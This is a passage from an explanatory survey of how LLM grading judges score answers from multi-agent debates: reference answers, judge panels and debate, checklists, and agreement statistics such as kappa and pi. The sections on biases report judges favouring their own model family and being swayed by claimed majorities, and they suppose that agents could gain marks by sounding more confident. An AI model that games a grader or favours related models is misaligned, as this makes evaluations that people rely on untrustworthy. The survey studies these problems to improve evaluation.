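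The last row of the table shows Feng and colleagues' own method, which uses this asymmetry. It accepts a match unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. When there is no match, it uses a short note on the facts, which a model has written from Wikipedia passages. The search for those passages uses only the question, so the agent's answer can't influence which ones are found. The method withheld less than half as much credit from correct answers as the two-label grader did, but gave more credit to wrong ones. This could be a good trade for error labelling, since fewer correct answers would receive an error type.

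### Panels and grading judges that debate

Several grading judges can vote on each verdict. If three of them each err on 10% of answers, and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 2.8% of answers (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). In practice the gain is smaller because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Badshah and Sajjad tested Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1 70B as a panel of judges. The same three models had each answered 100 questions from three question sets, giving nine combinations of model and question set. Three graduate students graded every answer. Agreement with the students' majority was measured by Cohen's kappa, which, like the previous measure, corrects for chance. The panel's vote agreed more closely than the best single model in five of the nine combinations, tied in two and did worse in two. But the best single model varied, and evaluators wouldn't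 know in advance which to choose. Averaged over all nine, kappa was 0.86 for the panel and 0.83 for Mistral, the best single judge. All three models are old, and a panel may improve less on a current model.

A panel needs judges that make different mistakes. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which examines automated grading of debate responses, judges from the same model family agreed especially closely. Their agreement may reflect shared habits. Three copies of one model, or three models from one company, are therefore a weaker check than three unrelated models of similar quality.

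Judges can also debate one another before settling on a score. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with six models that scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5. In the main version, one copy of a model was told to grade strictly and another to grade leniently. They read each other's scores and reasons and revised over four rounds. The final score was the average of their last scores.

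A single grading judge with ordinary instructions was closer to the human scores on average than the strict and lenient pair. Its typical error was 0.64 points on the essays, compared with 0.94 for the pair, and 0.68 on the summaries, compared with 0.81. It also ranked the essays more as people did. The strict role caused most of the pair's error. Used alone, the strict prompt put essay scores 0.75 points below the human average, and the lenient prompt put them 0.09 above. Averaging the two would have left the scores 0.33 too low, but after debate they were 0.59 too low because the lenient copies conceded more than the strict ones did.

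Two copies with the same neutral instructions had errors of 0.73 on essays and 0.69 on summaries, almost as good as a single grading judge. With Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models, this neutral debate did better than a single grading judge on both tasks. A single lenient judge had the smallest errors, at 0.58 and 0.50, but ranked the texts less well than a single neutral judge. Human scores in both sets were fairly high, so lenient scores may simply have been closer to them.

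These results come from essays and summaries, which have no reference answer, so they don't show that debate would harm the grading of short factual answers. A reference should make it harder for a strict grader to win the argument. But debate multiplies the number of calls, and these results give little reason to expect better verdicts. For short answers with a good reference, one recent model is a sensible default, with a second, unrelated model for cases that seem doubtful. The money saved by not using a panel is probably better spent on having people check a sample.

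### When one reference answer is not enough

A single reference works for questions with one short answer. If a question has several distinct correct answers, the question set has to list them, or the judge will mark some correct answers wrong. Chandak and colleagues also exclude translation, summarisation, proofs and code from their method, because good answers can differ too much from any reference. Running a program is a better way to test it.

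Long answers pose another problem because they can be partly right. A checklist breaks the reference into required points, and the grading judge checks the answer for each one. For the question about egg-laying mammals, the points would be the platypus and the echidnas. Agent A covers one point and B and C cover neither, a difference that a correct-or-incorrect verdict would hide. The checklist needs a separate check for false additions, since "the platypus, the echidnas and the kangaroos" would still cover both points.

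Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of organising such a check. The grading judge could list the points in the reference and look for each in the answer, list the claims in the answer and look for each in the reference, do both, or compare the texts as a whole. It then labelled the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, the results for three of these methods were:

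| Method | Opus-4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each point in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Compare as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Check each claim in the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |

Checking the answer's claims worked poorly because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the partial answers this way, but 87% when it checked the reference's points. Checking both was less accurate than checking only the reference's points and used more tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, where wrong answers contradict the reference instead of omitting part of it, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as comparing the texts as a whole.

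The large gap on ASQA partly reflects how Zhang built the test. The complete answers were copies of the reference and the partial ones contained the first half of its points, so grading with a checklist was almost the same as applying the rule that defined the labels. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but not exhaustive. One accepted answer gave the date the US states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. Under these looser labels, the checklist came last with all three models, though the methods differed by only a few answers.

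The evaluators of a debate have to decide whether "correct" means that everything in an answer is true or that the answer covers the whole reference. If it means coverage, the checklist should contain only points that the question asks for. Otherwise, an agent that gives a short, accurate answer will fail for leaving out background included in the reference.

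## How grading judges go wrong even with the reference answer

A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. The judge also has knowledge from its training, which can contradict the reference. The agent's wording can sway the judge too, and in a debate, agents' answers are often long, confident and full of remarks about what the other agents concluded.

### References that contradict the model's own knowledge

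*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading judges follow the reference or their own knowledge by giving them false references. It used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open and PopQA, which cover general facts, and SciQ, which covers science. It also used 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The true reference is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell, an unrelated person. Lee and colleagues combined each reference with each of two candidate answers:

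| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

A grading judge can get all four right without knowing the book.

The false references were made mainly in two ways. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same question set, such as one person's name with another's. A plausible swap replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. Thirteen models then graded the answers using the SimpleQA prompt. These are their results on SciQ with random swaps, in per cent. The last two columns split the accuracy with false references into its two pairings.

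| Grading judge | Accuracy, true references | Accuracy, false references | True answers rejected | Matching false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
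| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 45.7 | 68.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |

(For the last model, the paper's overall figure and its breakdown differ slightly.)

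A grader that gave every answer the same verdict would score 50% with the false references, and GPT-4o came close to doing that. It correctly rejected most of the true answers, which contradicted the reference, but it also rejected most of the answers that matched the reference. Qwen-3-4B-think, which reasons before it answers, correctly accepted nearly all the matching answers but also accepted about three quarters of the true ones, as if an answer could match either the reference or the facts.

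Further tests suggest that the models' own knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a reference that agreed with a model's own wrong answer, the model's grading accuracy hardly changed. False references lowered accuracy more when they named famous people than when they named obscure ones. On FreshQA, accuracy fell most for facts that never change, which models probably know best.

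Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following the reference. Their results support this for models that don't reason first. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy fell by 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 49.3 for the 32B model and 57.6 for the 72B model. Llama-3.1's drop did shrink with size, but only from 48.0 points to 41.1.

Reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy only slightly for the small Qwen-3 model, from 44.3 points to 40.0, but reduced it from 49.3 points to 13.8 for the 30B model. GPT-5, which also reasons, lost 2.3 points, and no more than 2.8 on any of the four question sets with either kind of swap, so the paper's statement that all the judges lost substantial accuracy doesn't fit it. Greater capacity does seem to help when the model reasons, although two sizes of Qwen and one GPT model are a small sample, and GPT-5 differs from the others in more than size.

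Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic in *Task Matters*. On 50 answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o's verdicts and those of human annotators, and 0.90 between the annotators. In one disagreement, the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer being graded matched this but recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o rejected it. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the reference, though the rejection would be correct under a prompt that forbids false additions.

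Sun and colleagues also suspect that stronger models may be worse graders in this respect. GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse at answering questions from implausible passages that contradicted its knowledge than from passages that agreed with it. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a grading judge, so GPT-5's results in the direct test are better evidence about grading. All thirteen models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, so evaluators who use a newer one should repeat the test on a few dozen of their own questions.

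### Outdated and wrong references

Random swaps exaggerate the problem for ordinary question sets, because mistakes in real references are usually less absurd than Bing Russell and more like the plausible swaps. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and from 98.0% to 89.6% on FreshQA, while GPT-5 stayed above 98% on both. On FreshQA, grading judges followed references most readily for facts that change quickly, which suggests that they usually follow outdated references.

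A grading judge that follows a wrong reference will reproduce its mistake. When SciQ's reference answers were replaced with plausible false ones, GPT-5 rejected 96.4% of the true answers, as instructed. GPT-4o followed the false references less consistently, accepting only 60.5% of the answers that matched them, but it still rejected 93.7% of the true answers. It could therefore fail both an agent that answered correctly and an agent that agreed with the reference.

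In a debate, one wrong reference affects the grading of every agent's answers in every round, so adding agents or rounds only repeats the error. Suppose the reference for the question about egg-laying mammals were just "the platypus". An agent that starts with "only the platypus" and then switches to "the platypus and the echidnas" has corrected its mistake, but the judge would grade its first answer correct and its second incorrect.

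Better prompts can't fix errors caused by bad reference answers, so evaluators have to find the bad references. One way is to have a strong model answer each question without seeing the reference, then check by hand the questions where its answer differs from the reference. Questions are also worth checking when several unrelated agents give the same initial answer and it is marked wrong.

### Long and confident answers

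Most measurements of bias come from a different task, in which a model compares two answers without a reference. To test for length bias, researchers pad one answer and see whether the model's preference changes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), for example, prompts a model to add relevant sentences that contain no new information.

The direction of length bias depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was cut off and the longer one was complete, all five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. A preference for the longer answer can therefore be justified, so a useful test of length bias has to separate padding from content.

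No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how padding alone changes a judge's verdict on a short factual answer when the judge has the reference. The effect is probably smaller than without the reference, because the judge has a specific answer to look for. But a long wrong answer has more chances to mention the right one somewhere. A careless judge could pass an agent that discusses the echidnas for a paragraph and then settles on "only the platypus".

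The evidence that an answer's confidence affects its grade is also indirect. Lee and colleagues cite *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, a 2025 paper by three of them and others, as evidence that model judges favour answers without phrases such as "I'm not sure". If judges still do this when they have a reference answer, an agent could gain marks during a debate just by sounding surer of the same answer.

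Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how an answer's emotional tone affects automated judges. They compared seven language models with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the researchers rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased overall but cost about 37 times as much, which matters when grading thousands of answers. These comparisons had no reference answer, and an angry answer isn't the same as a confident one, so the effect of a confident tone on reference-based grading remains unmeasured.

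### Remarks about the other agents' answers

By the last round, an agent may write, "Agents 1 and 3 both conclude that only the platypus lays eggs, and I agree." To the grading judge, this is a claim that most others support the answer. Batra found that debate makes unanimous wrong answers more common, so the claim can be accurate even when the answer is wrong.

Researchers have tested similar claims by adding a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that falsely claiming most people preferred the wrong answer sharply reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models resisted such claims better than other models did on factual questions, but only about as well on questions of preference. They often began their written reasoning with an independent assessment, then shifted towards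 the supposed majority. Lukassen and colleagues found that several typed decision models also sided with a claimed majority.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a claimed majority sways a grading judge that reads debate transcripts and has the reference answer. The effect should be weaker in that case, because the judge can check the answer against the reference. The experiments also don't cover the risk that a grading judge, like a rule-based extractor, mistakes another agent's answer for the one it is grading.

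### Grading judges related to an agent

A grading judge that favours agents from its own model family can change how the agents rank. In a study that compares agents, this is worse than being equally lenient with all of them, which raises every score.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much judges favour their own outputs on tasks where a program could establish the truth. For each of twelve models, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed failed requirements in its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On IFEval, which sets simple requirements such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. On LiveCodeBench, where the models judged whether code would pass particular tests, most ratios were clearly above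 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed unrelated models' failures wrongly. It must have done so at most about 5% of the time, since the rate for its own outputs cannot exceed 100%.

The ratio alone doesn't show how far an agent's score will shift. Suppose two agents, one of them from the grading judge's model family, each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts all their correct answers. If it also accepts 2% of the unrelated agent's wrong answers and 3% of the related agent's, they score 60.8% and 61.2%. If it accepts 20% and 30%, they score 68% and 72%. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, but only the second gap is likely to mislead anyone. A judge that rarely accepts wrong answers from any agent can't favour its own family by much.

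Larger effects appear where the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also on medical questions, judges ranked eight answers from best to worst. They placed the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did. One of those two answers was often the judge's own, so the result doesn't separate preference for the family from preference for the judge's own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families.

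Not all judges show this preference. The smaller model Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down in *Play Favorites*, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign of family preference among its judges. None of these experiments measured family preference in grading short factual answers against a reference. Evaluators who grade such answers can check for it by having two unrelated models grade the same answers and comparing their verdicts for each agent.

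### Scoring the reasoning

Some evaluators ask the grading judge to score how well an agent reasoned instead of giving a verdict. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, had copies of GPT-4o-mini debate the quality of student essays. One agent, the Advocate, argued for an essay's strengths, and another, the Skeptic, argued for its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then scored each argument from 1 to 3 on three criteria. An argument's total was the sum of these scores, or zero if it had a severe failure such as invented evidence.

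Most of the scores were the maximum of 3: 76.5% for following instructions, 79.3% for justification and 93.1% for use of evidence. The scale is saturated, meaning it has almost no room to show differences between arguments. Two arguments drawn at random will both get a 3 for evidence 87% of the time (0.931² ≈ 0.87), for justification 63% of the time and for instructions 59% of the time.

Averaging over many debates doesn't solve this. Suppose two agents wrote the same number of arguments, and the low scores were split as unevenly as possible, with one agent getting every evidence score below 3. Those scores would cover 13.8% of that agent's arguments. If each were a 2, the agents' averages would still be only 0.14 apart, at 3.00 and 2.86. A large sample could establish that the gap is real, but it would only show which agent fails more often, not whose arguments are better among the great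 majority that got full marks.

The remaining differences may have little to do with reasoning. The Advocate passed the check for following instructions 93.6% of the time and the Skeptic 84.2%, mainly because the Skeptic kept discussing the placeholders that hide names in the essays, which it had been told to ignore. No people scored the arguments, so the high marks could reflect good arguments or a lenient grader. The grader, GPT-5-mini, also comes from the same company as the agents.

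In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati and colleagues ask whether such scores track correctness. They plan to test this on essays, school mathematics and factual questions, but their results cover only the essays and include no correlation between the scores and correct final answers. The average correlation between the scores and the probabilities that the agents' model assigned to its own words was 0.335 for the supportive agent and 0.177 for the critical one. Each figure uses the best of many measures the researchers tried, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Nearly all the underlying figures are averages of the two sets of essay results in the early-token paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

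Bilgin and colleagues provide somewhat closer evidence. Their debate judge scored the agents' reasoning and used the scores to choose the group's answer. With five copies of the small model Phi-4 on MMLU, this method reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the best of the other decision rules. On questions about legal contracts, it reached 64.2%, below the 65.2% of an early majority vote. The advantage also shrank with stronger agents. GPT-5-mini, which did the scoring, may have known many of the MMLU answers and given higher marks to arguments that reached them. For now, there is no good evidence that an agent's reasoning score can be used as a measure of its accuracy, and evaluators should report the two separately.

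### Remedies and their limits

For short factual questions, the simplest precaution is to show the grading judge only the extracted answer, which removes padding, tone and remarks about other agents. The biases above suggest this would help, but no one seems to have measured the gain directly. The extraction must be accurate, and it can hide a contradiction elsewhere in the response. It also won't make the judge follow the reference, because the false answers in Lee and colleagues' experiment were already single sentences.

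Evaluators should also remove the names of models and agents. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested judges on answers labelled with a source or a year. The judges favoured answers labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", and answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950. None of their explanations mentioned the labels, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias. Removing names is easy, but a model may still recognise its own style, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is related to this ability. A short extracted answer shows less of that style than a full response.

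Explicitly telling the judge to follow the reference helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade only by the reference, even where it differed from the model's own knowledge. On SciQ, this cut the drop in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1 with random swaps, and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Adding worked examples with false references didn't help on SciQ.

Asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict reduced the drop to 17.8 points with plausible swaps but increased it to 66.2 with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this step had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the explanation relied on the model's own knowledge instead of the reference. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and then rejected the answer that matched it.

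Models trained to reason, at least the larger ones, did much better than GPT-4o with such a prompt. The evidence best supports using a strong reasoning model when the judge must follow a reference, and such a model may also resist claims that a majority favours a particular answer to a factual question. But it can still favour its own answers. More reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval, and GPT-5 had the highest self-preference ratio on both IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

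For that reason, the grading judge should come from a model family that has no agent in the debate. If every suitable family already has an agent in it, a panel of judges is the next best option. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't eliminate it.

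## Measuring agreement between judges and human raters

Evaluators can estimate how often a grading judge errs by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same sample of answers. Several statistics summarise the comparison, but some can look good even when the judge's accuracy figures are ten points off.

### A worked example

In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions about safety regulations that the public had sent to South Korea's fire agency. GPT-4o graded each response as correct or incorrect, using the agency's official replies as reference answers. Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's own responses, using the official replies and the relevant legal texts. The following figures compare their verdicts with the judge's, as percentages of all the responses they graded.

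| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| **Total** | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

If the people's verdicts count as the truth, the four cells are the true positives (TP = 0.612), false positives (FP = 0.009), false negatives (FN = 0.108) and true negatives (TN = 0.271). Percent agreement is the share of answers on which both sides gave the same verdict:

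percent agreement = TP + TN = 0.612 + 0.271 = 0.883

Two raters who marked answers at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both subtract this chance agreement, using the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

The two measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate of marking answers correct. Here the people's rate is h = 0.720 and the judge's is j = 0.621:

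chance agreement = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j) = 0.447 + 0.106 = 0.553

kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

Scott's pi assumes that both raters share one underlying rate, which it estimates as the average, m = 0.6705:

chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)² = 0.450 + 0.109 = 0.558

pi = (0.883 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) = 0.74

The argument for pi is that kappa partly adjusts for a judge's tendency to mark more harshly or more leniently than people, which is part of what evaluators want to measure. For verdicts of correct or incorrect, though, the choice between the measures rarely matters much, because with two labels their chance terms differ by only (h − j)²/2, which is 0.005 in this example.

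### Sensitivity, specificity and the total

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 0.612 / 0.720 = 0.85

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 0.271 / 0.280 = 0.97

GPT-4o almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected about one in seven correct answers. So it put accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from human raters.

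Percent agreement doesn't show this gap because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. The judge's total differs from the people's by FP − FN, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the disagreements, still 11.7% of the answers, had split evenly between the two kinds. Agreement would still be 88.3% and the judge's accuracy figure would be exactly right, yet kappa and pi would both fall slightly, to 0.71. On a widely used scale, any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so both cases get the same label.

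The false rejections matter even more for error labelling. GPT-4o rejected 37.9% of all responses, including some that people considered correct (10.8% of all responses). If evaluators gave every rejected response an error label, more than a quarter of the labels would describe errors that people didn't find.

Chae and colleagues suggest in one place that the judge was strict because it rejected accurate answers as too vague, and in another that it mostly rejected answers with more detail than a short official reply. Both are possible, since the prompt required answers to be "sufficiently comprehensive" and had no rule about extra detail. GPT-4o was grading its own responses, so any self-preference was too weak to make it lenient.

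### When most answers get the same verdict

Kappa depends on the proportion of answers that are correct as well as on how good the judge is. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 can therefore have a different kappa for each of three agents of different ability.

| Agent's true accuracy | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
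| 95% | 90% | 0.43 |

The judge makes mistakes at the same rate throughout, but kappa falls because two raters who both mark nearly everything correct would agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better than chance. A low kappa for a strong agent is therefore weak evidence that the judge grades it badly, and kappas aren't directly comparable across agents or question sets with very different accuracies. Percent agreement, in contrast, can overrate a judge. A judge that marked every answer correct would agree with people on 95% of the strongest agent's answers, but its kappa would be 0.

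In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) tested models on Japan's national school assessment. In an extreme case, two human raters agreed on the marks for 70% of GPT-5's answers to ten open-ended mathematics questions, but their kappa was 0.00.

The researchers attribute this to the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers. More exactly, their figures imply that one rater marked all ten GPT-5 answers correct and the other marked seven correct. No other split gives the raters' average score of 85%, 70% agreement and a kappa of zero. When one rater uses a single label, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the other rater does. Scott's pi would be −0.18 for the same ten answers.

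Kappa is also undefined when both raters give every answer the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in the Japanese-language test, where both raters marked all four of Gemma-3-12B's open-ended answers incorrect. For samples this small, the four counts in the confusion table are more informative than any coefficient.

### Thirteen judges in 2024

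The best-known validation of judges that are given a reference answer is *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with the 2026 study of padded answers. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short answers. Eleven language models, two string-matching programs and people then graded the answers.

The researchers report Scott's pi multiplied by 100. Human raters reached 96.2, and the best judge, Llama-3 70B, was 8 points lower. (One appendix prints Cohen's chance term under the name of Scott's pi, but the two hardly differ at such high agreement.)

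That gap is probably too large, because Thakur and colleagues compared each of three raters with the majority of the three, which includes the rater's own vote, but compared the judges with a single person. With three raters and two labels, raters on average disagree with one another exactly twice as often as with the majority. The raters' 98.5% agreement with the majority therefore corresponds to about 97% agreement with one another, or a pi of roughly 92. On that basis, the best judge was about 4 points behind.

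Most of the judges were lenient. To measure this, the researchers assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P, and otherwise guesses, marking the answer correct with probability L. Both follow from sensitivity and specificity:

P = sensitivity + specificity − 1

L = (1 − specificity) / (1 − P)

L was between 0.69 and 0.99 for ten of the eleven language models, so these models tended to accept answers when in doubt. The same formula gives 0.18 for GPT-4o in the fire-safety study. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge will be lenient, or apply one study's correction to another.

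A lenient judge can still give scores that are too low. GPT-4 Turbo was lenient (L = 0.69), yet it scored seven of the nine models lower than people did. About 70% of the answers were correct, so the judge had more opportunities to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

Specificity also depended on the kind of wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". For Llama-3 70B, the rates were 96.6% and 23.3%. If the agents in a debate move from plainly wrong answers to vague ones, judges like these will accept more of their mistakes in later rounds, and debate will look more helpful than it is.

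Many judges also made much cruder errors, rejecting some answers that matched a reference word for word. Several, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted a fair number of answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Longer instructions slightly helped the best judges but made the weaker ones agree less with people. Current models should do better on such simple tests, but evaluators can check by submitting the references and some nonsense as answers before they pay anyone to mark a sample.

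Weak judges were often good enough to rank models. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, and a program that checked whether the answer contained a reference answer had 0.64, but both put the nine models in almost the same order as people did. The models' scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%, which made them fairly easy to rank. Counting the answers that agents lose or repair in a debate requires judging each answer correctly, and a judge that ranks models well may not do that.

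### More recent validations

Later studies differ widely in how closely judges agree with people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of answers from systems that look up documents before responding. Three trained annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Its judge, the Portuguese-language model Sabiá-4, decided whether each answer met each item on a checklist. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and three people scored a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness.

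| Study | Judge | Sample | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Mixtral-8x22B, the best of 54 | 1,994 answers | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,994 answers | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Santos and colleagues | Sabiá-4 | 200 checklist items | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |
| Farinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 43 answers from each of two versions of a chatbot | 0.60 | 0.14 and 0.46 |

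The rows use different scales and questions, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Comparing the last two columns within each row is more useful.

Newer models did not consistently agree more with human raters. In the largest study, Llama-3 70B, which had done best in 2024, was again near the top with a kappa of 0.81, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (0.77) and the chat version of GPT-5 (0.72). A more capable model may apply a stricter or looser standard than the annotators did, which lowers agreement. On short answers suited to matching, the larger judges in Chandak and colleagues' experiment had already agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

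The Brazilian figures are less certain than a sample of 200 suggests. The checklist items come from only 55 answers (five models each answered eleven questions), and items from the same answer are related. The researchers also refined the judge's prompt by studying its disagreements with human annotations. If those annotations were part of the validation sample, the reported agreement is too high. Evaluators who adjust a prompt this way need to test the final version on answers they haven't used.

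The chatbot study is small, and its raters often disagreed about correctness, giving the same score on only 56% of the answers from the deployed version. Its most useful result is the comparison between two versions of the same small language model. The deployed version was compressed to save memory, and the other ran at full precision on a different service. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same score as the human consensus on 18 of 43 answers from the compressed version and 30 of 43 from the full-precision version. On average, people scored the full-precision version about 0.19 points higher, but the judge scored it only about 0.04 points higher.

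### Human agreement as a ceiling

Santos and colleagues call the 94.5% agreement between their two raters the practical ceiling for the judge, because a judge can't be expected to agree with everyone when careful people disagree about some answers. This is a sensible target, since a judge at 75% agreement looks poor if people agree on 95% of the answers, but about as good as anyone could ask for if they agree on 76%.

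The rate at which human raters agree with each other isn't a strict limit on how often a judge can agree with them. When two raters give different verdicts on an answer, a judge must agree with one of them. If the raters disagree on 5.5% of items, a judge could agree with them on an average of up to 97.25% of items. A judge that is more accurate than the raters should agree with them more often than they agree with each other. For example, if two people each err independently on 5% of answers, they will agree with each other on 90.5%, and a judge that is always right will agree with each of them on 95%.

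Han and colleagues built a test around this comparison. They put a judge in a group with the three annotators and asked whether its agreement would give it away. The test uses a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the people − average kappa among the people) / standard deviation of the kappas among the people

Judges first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Correlation isn't sufficient by itself, because a judge that always scored answers 0.3 points too low could still have a perfect correlation. A second test used z-scores, counting a judge as "human-like" if its z-score was between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. GPT-4o failed with a z-score of −1.55, and the chat version of GPT-5 failed with −1.85.

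Three annotators make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. If all three pairs agreed to almost the same degree, the standard deviation would be close to zero and nearly every judge would fall outside the human range. One careless annotator would widen the range, and more judges would fall within it. The human average is also uncertain. The study reports a kappa of 0.801 among people, yet Qwen3-30B, at 0.780, got a z-score of −0.04, which would make it almost exactly average. The researchers recalculated the human figures for each group, and the z-scores near zero imply an average of about 0.78.

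The super-consistent judges exceeded the 0.801 baseline by at most 0.012. Han and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. For questions with one short correct answer, higher reliability is the more likely explanation, because there is less to disagree about. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, so evaluators would need to check the facts for the answers on which the judge and the people differ.

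A judge that passes as a human rater may still compare agents unfairly, because it can be within the human range on average while being lenient towards one agent.

### Drawing the sample

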